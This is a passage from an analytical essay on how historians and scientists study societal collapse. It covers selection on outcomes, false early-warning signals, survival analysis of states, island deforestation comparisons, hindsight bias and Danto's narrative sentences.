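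Boettiger and Hastings consider these alarms false even though the populations did crash, because when the forecast would have been made, each population was still much more likely to recover than to crash. The ecologist John Drake replied that the pattern might still help to forecast chance crashes. Arithmetically, he has a point. If a sign is more common before crashes than at other times, a crash is more likely when the sign appears, though perhaps not by much. Suppose that 1 per cent of populations crash, and that the sign appears in 60 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the rest. Then a population with the sign has about a 2 per cent chance of crashing, and about 98 of every 100 alarms are false.

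In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) replied to Drake with a system that cannot collapse. Chance repeatedly pushes a quantity away from zero, but the quantity always tends to return and has no second state to fall into. They selected the runs that had at some point strayed unusually far from zero and found the same rise in variance and autocorrelation just beforehand. These signs therefore accompany any large chance excursion, whether or not the system is near a tipping point. Such excursions are also quick, so even a correct alarm would leave little time to act.

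Boettiger and Hastings avoided the error in one test by fitting each of the 266 records to a model of a system approaching a tipping point. The model's parameter m should be negative if the system is getting closer to that point and about zero if it is stable. None of the 266 estimates differed from zero. The simpler method counts any rise in variance as a warning, whatever caused it. The model instead requires the pattern produced when the pull back toward a stable level weakens, and a sudden move away from that level does not fit. Boettiger and Hastings caution that the model-based test could still be subject to the fallacy in other circumstances.

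The lesson applies fairly directly to historians. If an unlucky run of droughts and lost battles brings down a society, its last few decades will be bad, and a historian who reads only about those decades will see a society in decline. Other societies with the same institutions may have begun equally bad runs and then recovered after a good harvest. This problem differs from hindsight bias in human judgement, because the simulated populations looked doomed without anyone misremembering anything. The simulation can't show how many real collapses were bad luck. Boettiger and Hastings say that with historical data we often do not know whether a large change came from chance or from worsening conditions.

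The obvious remedy is to include survivors, but early warning signals sometimes perform poorly when researchers do so. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) tested whether the signals could distinguish honey bee colonies that later collapsed from those that survived, and found that they gave no actionable warning. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals although they have no tipping point.

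### When choosing by outcome is sound

Studying collapses is still legitimate. A single collapse is enough to show that something can happen, and collapses are also the right cases to study for some other purposes.

Suppose someone claims that clearing forests is a necessary condition of collapse, so that no society collapses unless it has first cleared its forests. Survivors cannot refute this claim, whether or not they cleared their forests. Only a collapse without clearing can refute it, and the invented example has 20 of those. Testing the converse claim, that every society that clears its forests collapses, requires looking for survivors that had cleared theirs.

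Passing the test for a necessary condition may mean very little, though, because the condition may be common to all societies, as eating food is. A failed test may also mean little if the researcher has defined the condition differently from the theory. Geddes counted a country as threatened only if it had lost a war, a far greater threat than the one France faced before 1789, so she accepted that the revolutions in Mexico and Nicaragua did not refute Skocpol.

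Collapses are also the right cases to study when working out how a particular collapse happened. Geddes thinks studies of selected cases are "ideal for digging into the details of how phenomena come about" and for suggesting causes that nobody had considered. An archaeologist who can date the last palm, the first sign of hunger and the first burned house on one island can rule out some explanations of what happened there without studying a second island. For example, hunger can't have caused the fires if the houses burned before the hunger began.

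It is less clear how much a single collapse can show without a comparison. In *Insights and Pitfalls*, the political scientists Collier and Mahoney argue that researchers who study a few cases in depth need to worry about selection bias even if they do not care whether their findings generalise. One reason to agree is that "deforestation ruined this island" means that the island would have done better with its trees, which is hard to judge without some idea of how similar places with trees fared. People usually have some idea. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, point out that background cases often play a key role in the study of a single case, though researchers bring them in informally. The danger is that a writer on collapse will use other famous collapses as the background cases.

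Researchers who choose cases by outcome can still learn about risk if they include both outcomes. Epidemiologists use this approach, called a case-control design, for rare diseases, because a random sample of the public would contain hardly any patients. They compare how many people in a group with the disease and a group without it had been exposed to the suspected cause.

In the forest example, the historian could keep the 100 collapses and add 100 survivors picked at random. If clearing was common among survivors, about 80 of the 100 survivors would have cleared their forests, and if it was rare, about 20 would have. The historian could then tell the two cases apart by studying 200 societies rather than 1,000.

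The historian can't read the collapse rate directly from this sample. If clearing was rare among survivors, 80 of the 100 sampled societies that cleared collapsed, but 80 per cent is far too high because the sample includes every collapse and only a ninth of the survivors. The sample does give the correct relative odds. The odds of collapse are 16 times as high for societies that cleared as for those that didn't, both in the sample (80:20 versus 20:80) and among all 1,000 societies (80:180 versus 20:720). To recover the actual risk, the historian also needs the base rate. Each sampled survivor represents nine, so the 20 that cleared represent 180, and the risk is 80 out of 260, which is again 31 per cent.

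All this assumes that the historian picked the survivors without regard to their forests. If the historian picks survivors known for protecting their forests, forest protection will seem common among survivors even if clearing has no effect on survival. Diamond's chapter on successes runs this risk, since it includes Tikopia and Japan partly because of how they managed their trees. The historian also has to look equally hard for clearing in both groups. If archaeologists have drilled for pollen mostly on islands whose societies collapsed, clearing will seem rarer among survivors than it was.

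The date at which a study ends can also affect its conclusions. Geddes's last example is an essay by the economist Albert Hirschman on inflation in Chile, which had fallen from 84 per cent in 1955 to 10 per cent in 1961, when his figures ended. Hirschman suggested that rival groups would eventually see that pushing up prices and wages was futile. Geddes extended the figures to 1972 and found no sign that anyone had learned this. The low rates of 1960 and 1961 seemed to result from the policies of one conservative government. Histories of collapse have the same weakness. An observer in 700 could have classed the Byzantine Empire as a collapse, but by 1000 it would have been classed as a survivor. It is safer to choose the period before classifying the cases, for example by asking which societies survived for 200 years after they cleared their forests.

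## What do we find when survivors are counted?

Degroot's count of studies measured what historians write about, not how societies fared. Finding out how they fared requires a list of societies, islands or regions chosen without regard to whether they collapsed. Several teams have tried to make such a list, but each list has gaps that affect what it can show.

### Forests on 69 islands

The Pacific islands are well suited to this kind of comparison because people with related languages settled islands that differed greatly in size, rainfall and remoteness. When Europeans arrived, some islands still had their forests and others had almost no trees. In *Environmental predictors of pre-European deforestation on Pacific islands*, Rolett and Diamond (2004) used early European visitors' reports to score forest loss on 69 islands, and tested which of nine environmental features were associated with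 it. Islands that had kept their trees entered the sample on the same terms as islands that had lost them, which gave the study the kind of sample that the historian in the invented forest example lacked.

Dry, small and remote islands had lost more forest, and so had islands far from the equator, where trees grow more slowly. Islands that received volcanic ash had lost less, because ash restores nutrients that soils lose with age. Easter Island is dry by Pacific standards, low, cool and extremely remote. RNZ's *Deforestation played greater part in downfall of Easter Island culture* (2004) reported that the island's conditions ranked third from the bottom among the 69 islands. According to the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *UH Anthropologist Examines Deforestation Across the Pacific*, the three most vulnerable islands in the model are Easter Island and two tiny islands in the Hawaiian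 chain, Necker and Nihoa, all of which had lost every tree.

Easter Island is therefore a poor guide to what usually happens when people settle an island and start felling trees. The same amount of felling would probably have done less damage on a wetter island with neighbours nearby. This also weakens Diamond's comparison of the island with the planet. Earth is also isolated, but nothing in the study suggests that its forests generally grow back as slowly.

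But if settlers from one island carried their habits to three others, four similar results may be one result repeated, a difficulty known as Galton's problem. In *Cultural and Environmental Predictors of Pre-European Deforestation on Pacific Islands*, Atkinson, Coomber and colleagues (2016) therefore reanalysed the scores using the distances between the islands and a family tree of the islanders' languages, which shows how closely the peoples were related. Their sample had 80 sites on 67 islands because, like the earlier study, they treated the wet and dry sides of 13 islands separately.

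Rainfall was the strongest predictor of forest loss. Together with elevation, isolation, latitude and moderate falls of volcanic ash, it accounted for about 69 per cent of the variation. The analysis did not support an effect of island size. Related peoples tended to have similar forests, but this pattern disappeared when the analysis controlled for their environments.

Atkinson and colleagues also tested farming methods and land ownership. Societies that relied on irrigated farming, usually of taro, had lost more forest than the environment alone would predict, although some researchers had expected irrigation's higher yields to reduce forest loss. Whether individuals or an elite owned the land made no detectable difference. A model that included irrigation explained about 71 per cent of the variation, hardly more than before. The islanders still had choices, since more than a quarter of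 the variation remains unexplained, but deforestation is weak evidence that an island's people were unusually reckless.

Both studies measure deforestation, which can happen without a society collapsing. Rolett and Diamond assume that deforestation contributed to collapse on Easter Island and Mangareva, but their scores can't test this. Both studies also left out six islands that had no permanent settlement before Europeans came, including Pitcairn and Henderson, whose people had all left or died. Leaving them out is sensible in a study of how settled peoples treat forests, but a study of collapse would need to include them.

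### Thirty thousand years of downturns

Archaeologists can track the population of a society that left no writing by counting radiocarbon dates. Each dated hearth or bone has a margin of error, so researchers add up the probabilities for all the dates from a region. The resulting curve should be higher when more people were living there. Riris, Silva and colleagues did this for 16 regions from the Arctic to the tropics, over 30,000 years, in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024). They fitted a model of steady growth to each region, simulated dates from the model 1,000 times, and recorded a downturn whenever the real curve fell below the simulated range for more than ten years.

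Researchers found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years. In about a third, activity fell by more than half. Activity was still below its starting level at the end of 133 downturns (86 per cent), though in 63 cases it had returned to 90 per cent of that level.

Riris and colleagues gave each downturn two scores. If b is the level at the start, x the lowest level and e the level at the end, then

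resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| ÷ (|b| + |b − x|)

resilience = 2|b − x| ÷ (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

A region that starts at 100, falls to 60 and ends at 90 has a resistance of 0.43 and a resilience of 0.6. "Resilience" here measures only how much of its loss the region recovered, not whether a society kept its identity. Growth beyond the starting level also lowers the score, so a region that ends at 110 scores the same as one that ends at 90. Three regions (the Central China Plains, the Caribbean and Korea) had low average scores partly for this reason, and Riris and colleagues sensibly read those scores as signs of fast recovery.

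Their main finding is that populations with more frequent downturns resisted later ones better and recovered more fully. They suggest that people learned from each crisis and passed the knowledge on. That may be true, but two other processes could produce the same result.

Survivorship could explain some of the link between frequency and resistance. A region can only have a fifth downturn if people came through the first four, so the regions with long sequences may have been sturdier from the start. Some of the link could also come from how the study measures frequency. It divides a downturn's number in its region's sequence by how long that downturn lasted, so a fifth downturn scores 100 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years and 10 if it lasted 500. Short downturns therefore count as frequent ones, and they also have less time to become deep.

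Riris and colleagues didn't limit their sample to collapses, but they excluded studies that reported no downturn, so their data can't show how often populations avoided one. The data also provide limited evidence about causes, since 65 of the 154 downturns have no clear one. A falling curve could mean that people died or that they moved away.

### How long states last

For societies with better-dated histories, researchers can ask how long each one lasted. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, used survival analysis, a method that biologists apply to deaths and engineers to machine failures. It estimates the hazard, which is the risk that something that has already lasted t years will end at about that age:

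h(t) = f(t) ÷ S(t)

Here S(t) is the share of states that last at least t years, and f(t) is the share that end per year at age t. In humans, the hazard doubles roughly every six or seven years. An earlier study of 42 empires found that their hazard stayed constant, so a 200-year-old empire was as likely to end in the next year as a 20-year-old one.

Scheffer and colleagues used a much longer list, of 324 premodern states. A state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) reports a similar pattern in Europe, China and the early civilisations of the Americas.

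Some accounts describe this as a lifespan, as in Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). But states could last about 200 years on average without ageing, if each had a constant 0.5 per cent chance of ending every year. In that case, 8 per cent of them would reach 500. The evidence for ageing is that a state's risk of ending rises with age at first. Because the risk then stops rising, a 400-year-old state seems to be in no more danger than a 200-year-old one.

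Luke Kemp, a co-author who studies global catastrophic risks, defends the result in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The pattern held when the team left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived, and appeared again in a second sample of 291 polities from Seshat, a large databank on past societies. However, *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) lists Seshat among the main sources of the first sample, so the two samples must overlap, and the second is a weaker check than it sounds.

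The rules for entering the list could also exaggerate the rise. A state had to have institutions that worked without depending on its ruler's charisma. An empire that fell apart when its founder died would fail this test, and excluding such empires makes young states look safer than they were. This can hardly explain a rise that lasts two centuries, but it could make the early part steeper. The levelling off may also be misleading. If some states are frailer than others, the frail ones end first, and sturdier states make up a growing share of those that remain. The average risk can then stay flat even though each remaining state is becoming more fragile.

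The endings in Kemp's list include the ruin of political, economic and social institutions, but also a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another and Rome's change from republic to empire. Kemp says that separating real collapses from changes of elite would make the list far more useful. Until someone does so, the study gives only the rate at which states ended, and the rate of collapse must be lower.

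The study also can't show why older states were more vulnerable. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, rising inequality, growing complexity and institutions that exploit the population, but we can't tell from dates alone which of these was responsible. Kemp's BBC article adds that the first farmers of Europe and the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest recovered more slowly from shocks just before their populations crashed. Boettiger and Hastings showed that this kind of early warning sign can appear by chance, so we need to check whether it also appeared in periods when no crash followed.

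### Societies in crisis

The team behind Seshat has also built a database of crises, meaning periods of turmoil that often included violent struggles for power. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and Bennett, 2025) describes 168 of them, from prehistory to the industrial age. A crisis can end in reform or ruin, so choosing cases this way does not fix their outcome in advance.

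Members of the team report in SUERF's *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* that the vast majority of more than 150 cases brought massive loss of life and the failure of critical institutions, among other harms. A fair sample can therefore still show mostly bad outcomes. But this doesn't show that most societies under pressure fare this badly. If historians notice a crisis because people were fighting, a society that dealt with its troubles quietly may never enter the database. The result is also about harm, and a society can suffer terribly in a civil war yet survive and rebuild its institutions.

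The same team's *Navigating polycrisis*, on responses to a changing climate, found that environmental shocks led to anything from complete collapse to the survival of a society's main functions. To find out what helps, Hoyer and others studied four societies that avoided widespread violence through reform, according to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna: early Republican Rome, England during the Chartist movement for the vote, mid-nineteenth-century Russia, and the United States in the Progressive Era. These four cases were also chosen for their outcome, and Russia counts as a success only if the study ends well before 1917.

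### Three ways to leave a desert valley

Researchers who compare only a few societies can examine more closely what people did. *Social Transformation and Its Human Costs in the Prehispanic U.S. Southwest* (Hegmon, Peeples and colleagues, 2008) compares three farming cultures in the dry American Southwest, all of which eventually abandoned their old way of life.

The Mimbres people, in what is now New Mexico, faced a worsening climate and food shortages in the early twelfth century. Many left their villages for small, scattered hamlets and others moved away, but people reoccupied many of the villages within 50 to 100 years. In the Mesa Verde region further north, conditions worsened through the thirteenth century, and attackers massacred at least 41 people in one village. The main study area still had about 10,000 people in 1260 but was almost empty by 1280. Many of those people had probably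 gone south, where their descendants are among today's Pueblo peoples.

The Hohokam stayed where they were, around modern Phoenix. Their canals watered more than 16,000 acres and protected them from swings in rainfall, but also tied them to particular stretches of river. The wider trading network that might have given them somewhere to go had broken up. Skeletons from one large settlement show anaemia, bone loss and short lives. By about 1450 the irrigation system had stopped working and most of the population was gone, probably more through deaths than migration.

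Hegmon and colleagues tested an idea from ecology called the rigidity trap. The idea is that a tightly connected system that suppresses change can delay a transformation for a long time, but the transformation is harsher when it comes, much as putting out every small forest fire leaves more fuel for a big one. They ranked the three cultures from 1 (lowest) to 3 (highest) on ten measures of how severe the change was and ten measures of how rigid the society had been beforehand, such as the share of people in large settlements and the uniformity of their houses. The cultures' average ranks for severity were in the same order as their average ranks for rigidity.

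| | Average rigidity | Average severity | Severity on the seven measures available for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimbres | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Mesa Verde | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Hohokam | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

This is suggestive, but three cases would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The order of Mesa Verde and the Hohokam is also uncertain, because three of the severity measures have no score for the Hohokam and the two cultures differ by a total of only half a point on the other seven. Only the contrast with the Mimbres is clear. Someone who thinks a massacre is worse than generations of malnutrition could reasonably rank Mesa Verde as the most severe case.

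The comparison also doesn't include a culture that came through the same stresses with its villages intact, so it can't show how often transformations happen. It does give a reason to distrust empty ruins as a measure of disaster. Mesa Verde's abandoned villages look more dramatic, but the people who left them may have avoided what the Hohokam went through when they stayed.

### Whose collapse?

Kemp takes this doubt further in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of states since they first appeared about 5,000 years ago. By the time it was published, he had listed more than 440 states, from the first Egyptian dynasties to 2021. His "Goliaths" are large, dominating powers, such as the United States and China today. Kemp defines societal collapse as several systems of power failing together. NZCity quotes him as including "not just the state but also the economy" and potentially the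 population. This definition is much stricter than the one he uses in his list for the end of a state.

*The people's history of collapse*, an essay on the book, describes its objection that the usual histories rely on records and remains left mostly by emperors, nobles and the literate, who had the most to lose when a state fell. The sources are likely to present a tax collector's ruin as a general disaster, and farmers who stopped paying taxes probably wrote nothing. Kemp therefore asks whether collapse was a disaster for most people, and argues that inequality makes societies fragile while democratic participation makes them more resilient. In his BBC article, he cites one estimate that inequality in the late Western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the theoretical maximum.

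The argument is persuasive about how we judge collapses. Written laments are poor evidence that everybody suffered, but the lack of laments from farmers is also poor evidence that they did well, because farmers who starved left no records either. Bones, house sizes and the remains of meals can help show how people fared, and at the Hohokam settlement the bones showed ordinary life at its worst.

Elite records may also affect which events count as collapses. Scholars recognise a collapse partly by the loss of writing and monuments, which belonged mainly to elites. The written record breaks off sharply when a court vanishes, even if the villages carry on, but it may look fairly normal when the villages empty and the court keeps commissioning inscriptions.

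### What the lists leave out

Long lists are also subject to the streetlight effect. Kemp excluded city-states and peoples without states, and dropped 30 polities because it was unclear whether they were states or when they began and ended. Two of these were the Maya and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), so the longest list of its kind provides no direct evidence about two of the most famous collapses.

Small societies are hard to include in any list. A few hundred people in one valley may leave only a handful of radiocarbon dates, too few to stand out in the regional curve, and their traces may look much the same whether they starved or moved to the next valley. Leaving these societies out could make collapse look rarer or more common than it was, depending on how small societies usually ended.

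Even for a well-documented state, someone has to choose the dates. Kemp gives the example of Byzantium, whose end could be dated to its territorial losses in the seventh century, the crusaders' sack of Constantinople in 1204, or the city's fall in 1453. Counting from 395, when the Roman Empire was permanently divided, gives a lifespan of roughly 250, 809 or 1,058 years. The team ran its analysis with both early and late estimates, which is a good precaution but doesn't help if specialists share a habit, such as ending a period wherever the rulers changed.

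Conquest is a more serious problem, because it removes weak states in particular. Suppose harvests fail, the treasury is empty, and a neighbour invades before the state can recover or collapse. Historians will record a conquest, and nobody will know whether the state would have recovered. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when patients in a cancer trial die of something else. They can allow for it fairly easily if those deaths are unrelated to the cancer, but invaders prefer neighbours who are already in trouble.

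A computer simulation suggests how large the effect might be. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* models the growth and break-up of agrarian states in the Old World. In the simulation, only 30 per cent of states fell to internal crisis, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The model assumes that all such states eventually face an internal crisis, so the figure is not an estimate of what happened in history. But it shows that a list of internal collapses could miss most of the states that were heading for one.

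Scheffer and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting endings of every kind. But this means their hazard depends on a state's neighbours as well as its own health, so a rising risk might partly mean that rivals were catching up.

In the simulation, the largest empires all ended in internal crisis because no rival was strong enough to conquer them first. Remote societies had no strong neighbour to absorb them. So very large and very isolated societies are the most likely to decline all the way to a visible collapse. Three of the four cases that popular writers cite most are Rome, which was very large, and Easter Island and Norse Greenland, which were very isolated.

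## Why does decline look obvious only afterwards?

Once a society has visibly collapsed, it is easy to see its last centuries as a steady decline, but the people living then did not know that collapse would follow. Some of the reason decline looks more obvious afterwards is hindsight bias, and psychologists have measured how far it shifts people's judgements. Some of it also comes from the way historians describe events, and would remain even if nobody's judgement were biased.

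### One war with four endings

In a 1975 experiment, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of a war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The British went to war in 1814 after Gurkha raids across the border. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were fighting in their own mountains, while the older British commanders were used to the plains. Fischhoff wanted an event that the students could reason about without already knowing who had won.

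The students estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups received a false ending.

| Outcome | Average probability from students with no ending | Average probability from students who read that this had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
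| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The figures in the last column add up to 171 per cent, although Fischhoff asked each student for four probabilities that added up to 100. The groups all had the same evidence, but each rated the ending it was told as fairly likely. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, some of them about a near-riot in Atlanta or a patient in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

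The ending that students were given also affected which facts they thought mattered. In the account, the British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. One class rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale if they believed that the British had won, but at 4.11 if they believed that the Gurkhas had. Students who were not given an ending rated it at 4.28. A historian who knows that the Norse farms in Greenland failed may likewise give most weight to the evidence that fits the failure.

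Judging an outcome more likely after it has happened does not have to be a mistake, because the outcome can be evidence about the odds. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who has seen four similar wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas win a fifth war of this kind, the judge can reasonably raise the estimate of their chances from 50 to 60 per cent.

To separate bias from learning, Fischhoff told 80 other students how each story ended and asked them to answer as if they did not know. If they could set the ending aside, their answers should have matched those of students who had not been told it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points too high on average, only slightly less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. In a third experiment, he asked students to guess how others had answered without knowing the ending, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Historians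 face the same task when they try to work out what a Norse farmer or a Maya king could see coming.

Roese and Vohs (2012) report in *Hindsight Bias* that people see an outcome as more inevitable when they have a simple causal explanation for it. Surprising outcomes can also increase hindsight bias, but only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. Popular accounts of collapse usually offer both a surprise and an explanation, because they begin with a splendid ruin and then explain what destroyed the society that built it.

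### How large is the bias?

Psychologists often measure such effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found an average d of 0.39. At that size, someone who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than someone who doesn't about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17 and called it small. That is equivalent to a d of about 0.35, close to the later result. Judgments about history are not much like almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, for which both reviews found larger effects than for other kinds of question.

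Attempts to repeat the original study have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a d of 0.60, according to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. A Brazilian team repeated the same experiment with 431 people and found no significant difference between those who knew the ending and those who didn't, with a d of only 0.12 across all their comparisons (Seda and colleagues, *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, 2025). FORRT lists a second failure, by Pinto in 2024, but its subject and wording are so close to the Brazilian study's that both may describe the same data.

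Hindsight bias is probably real, but it is modest on average and doesn't appear every time. A shift of ten percentage points would raise a 20 per cent estimate of the chance of collapse to 30 per cent, which is still far from obvious. Only about 2 per cent of Fischhoff's students who read an ending called it certain. A book about a doomed society might have a stronger effect than one extra sentence, given what Roese and Vohs report about good stories. Even so, hindsight bias can hardly be the only reason the fall of Rome or Easter Island seems so predictable.

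Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct past perspectives might. Roese and Vohs recommend asking people to think of other explanations for what happened. But Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was as large in studies that tried to reduce it as in other studies.

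### Sentences that nobody could write at the time

The philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out in the 1960s that historians often describe events in terms of what happened later, which people at the time could not have known. Historians say the Thirty Years War began in May 1618, when Protestant rebels in Prague threw two imperial governors out of a castle window. Nobody could have written that in 1618, because nobody knew how long the war would last.

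Danto called such statements, which describe one event by referring to a later one, narrative sentences. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens and records it perfectly. The Chronicler could record Isaac Newton's birth only as the birth of a baby, because Newton had not yet become a famous scientist.

"The decline of Rome began here" is also a narrative sentence. It may be true, and a historian who writes it need not be biased. But a bad decade is the start of a decline, rather than a temporary setback, only if worse decades follow, and the people living through it cannot yet know whether they will. The historian makes a mistake only if they go on to ask why the Romans failed to notice that their decline had begun.

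Sometimes people also lack the idea they need to recognize what is in front of them. *What did Danto show?*, an essay that disputes how much Danto's argument matters, retells Charles Darwin's story of a field trip to a Welsh valley in 1831. Darwin and a geologist spent hours looking for fossils, and neither noticed the scored rocks and perched boulders that a glacier had left all around them. The glacier was long gone, so these facts did not depend on the future, but Darwin did not yet know what to look for. Norse farmers could likewise feel a cold summer without any notion of a Little Ice Age, a term from the twentieth century.

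The essay accepts Danto's examples but considers their practical importance negligible, because everyone knows that we must wait to explain things that aren't settled yet and that later ideas may improve on ours. This seems right as advice to historians, who can wait. It is less convincing when someone blames a past society for its blindness, because the critic is assuming that people at the time could have described events as we do.

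Danto's point is about knowledge, but people can often guess what they don't know. A citizen of Prague could have said in 1618 that a long war seemed to be starting. We would need evidence to tell how often such guesses are right.

### Two million cables

*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) used 1,952,029 declassified cables that American diplomats and the State Department exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, the department's historians included only 1,723 of these cables, fewer than one in a thousand, in an official record of American foreign policy. The researchers could therefore compare what seemed important at the time with what historians later thought important.

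Nobody had asked the diplomats for predictions, so the team built a score from 22 labels on each cable, such as its secrecy, its urgency, and whether it was meant for the president or the secretary of state. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables were about major events such as the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. The score also worked well on an artificial sample in which half the cables were important.

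Important cables were much harder to identify in the real archive, where historians had chosen 168 of about 322,000 cables from 1979. The team set the cut-off for an "important" cable at the score that best balanced false alarms against misses. They also trained a computer model on the cables from 1973 to 1978, including their full text, to imitate Danto's Chronicler.

| | Cables picked as important | Picked, and later chosen by historians | Picked, but not chosen | Chosen by historians, but missed |
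|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the diplomats' labels | 770 | 17 | 753 | 151 |
| Computer model | 200 | 27 | 173 | 141 |

Cables picked by score were about 40 times as likely as the average cable to end up in the official record. Yet 98 per cent of the picks were false alarms, because unimportant cables were so common, and the score missed nine-tenths of the important ones. The computer did better, but it was trained on historians' later choices for the earlier years, which nobody could have had in 1979. Even so, it missed most of the cables they chose. One of the cables it ranked lowest belonged to a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. Diplomats had treated the review as routine administration, but it became important to historians because of how gay rights developed afterwards.

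The test is somewhat unfair to the diplomats. A diplomat who labeled a cable secret was marking it as sensitive, and may not have thought it would interest anyone in thirty years. Historians also had no reason to print every cable about the same negotiation. The team read the computer's 173 false alarms, and 83 concerned the same subjects as cables the historians had chosen. If those count as successes, more than half of the computer's picks were right.

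Risi and colleagues also accept that people recognise some events as historic at once, such as the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall. Those events were sudden and public. The start of a long decline is usually neither, so it is probably more like the cable about hiring.

### The last tree

The best-known image in the literature on collapse is of an Easter Islander felling the island's last palm. In 1995, Diamond asked, "What were they thinking when they cut down the last palm tree?" (quoted in Discover's *The Demise of Easter Island's Eco-Collapse Parable*). In *Twilight at Easter* (2004), he asked why the islanders had been so foolish when the consequences "would have been so obvious to them". But in *Cocooned by privilege but driving on the edge*, he wrote that there was "no way they could know the consequences of deforestation", because they had no news of what had happened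 elsewhere.

Both answers can be partly right, because the islander could have known some parts of the scene and not others. Anyone who walked around the island could see that no other large palm was standing, and a canoe builder would have known there was no trunk for the next canoe. Neither fact required knowledge of the future, and if the island really had only one large palm left, somebody probably noticed.

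But calling a palm the "last" one also means that no palm would ever grow on Easter Island again. That depended on whether any nuts were still in the ground and whether rats would eat them. The hunger, the clan wars and the fall of the chiefs, if they happened as Diamond describes, were also still to come. An islander might have feared these events but could not have told from the tree that they would happen.

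Diamond also asks why the islanders didn't stop "before it was too late", but even now it is hard to say when it became too late. If rats were eating nearly all the nuts, the forest may have been past saving while thousands of palms still stood. In that case, cutting down the last tree made little difference, and the people who made the decisions that mattered could see plenty of trees.

The word "they" is also misleading, because many generations each saw a short part of the process and no single group watched the forest shrink from beginning to end. People decided to clear a garden or build a canoe, not to deforest the island. "Deforesting Easter Island" is our description of the combined result of those decisions.

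Diamond recognises that decline can be hard to see while it is happening. In a passage quoted in Sketchplanations' *Who cut down the last tree*, he suggests that Easter Island's palms had lost their economic importance long before anyone felled the last one that bore fruit. By then, the people who remembered the great trees were dead, and each year there were only smaller saplings to clear. On this account, whoever cut the last palm may have seen it as routine weeding.

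In Edge's *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, Diamond says that a slow trend can be hard to see when conditions vary a lot from year to year. He thinks this made it hard for the Norse to notice that Greenland was cooling, and for the Maya to notice that Yucatán was drying. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose harvests fall each year by 0.5 per cent of their original size, but also typically vary by 20 per cent in either direction with the weather. Even a farmer with perfect records and modern statistics would need about 42 years to be reasonably sure of the trend, and by then the average harvest would be down by a fifth.

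This explanation suits harvests and temperatures better than trees. The size of a forest doesn't swing sharply between good and bad years, so a person who counted the palms every ten years would have seen the trend easily. If the islanders missed it, the more likely reason is that nobody lived long enough to compare the beginning of the decline with the end.

### Warnings that came to nothing

Somebody nearly always says that their society is in decline, so the contemporary complaints that historians like to quote are weak evidence that a collapse was visible at the time. In the 40s BC, the historian Sallust traced Rome's moral decay to the destruction of its rival Carthage a century earlier. Not long afterwards, Livy wrote that Romans could bear neither their vices nor the cure for them. The empire had not yet reached its greatest extent, and in the west it lasted about another 500 years.

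Suppose that one prominent Roman made such a complaint in every generation from Sallust to the end of the western empire. That makes about 20 complaints, of which only the last came just before the fall. A historian who looked only at the final generation might conclude from its complaint that the signs of collapse were clear. But every earlier generation had a similar complaint, so the last one is no evidence that the signs had become clearer. The simulated populations that gave false early warnings raise the same problem in numerical data.

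As with cleared forests, the cases without a collapse matter too, but counting the warnings that came to nothing is hard for three reasons.

Old warnings are often vague, and a prediction of "ruin" with no date can nearly always be matched to some later misfortune. Sallust lived through the civil wars that destroyed the Roman Republic, so an admirer could say his warnings were right about the Republic even if the empire went on to flourish.

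Whether a warning counts as a false alarm also depends on how long we wait. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, discuss cables from 1974 and 1975 in which American diplomats described the Afghan president, Mohammed Daoud, as insecure. They consider it a success that analysts raised no alarm, because Daoud's government did not fall in the mid-1970s. But it fell in April 1978, in a coup that killed him. The cables therefore look like a false alarm if we allow two years for the government to fall, but a good forecast if we allow five.

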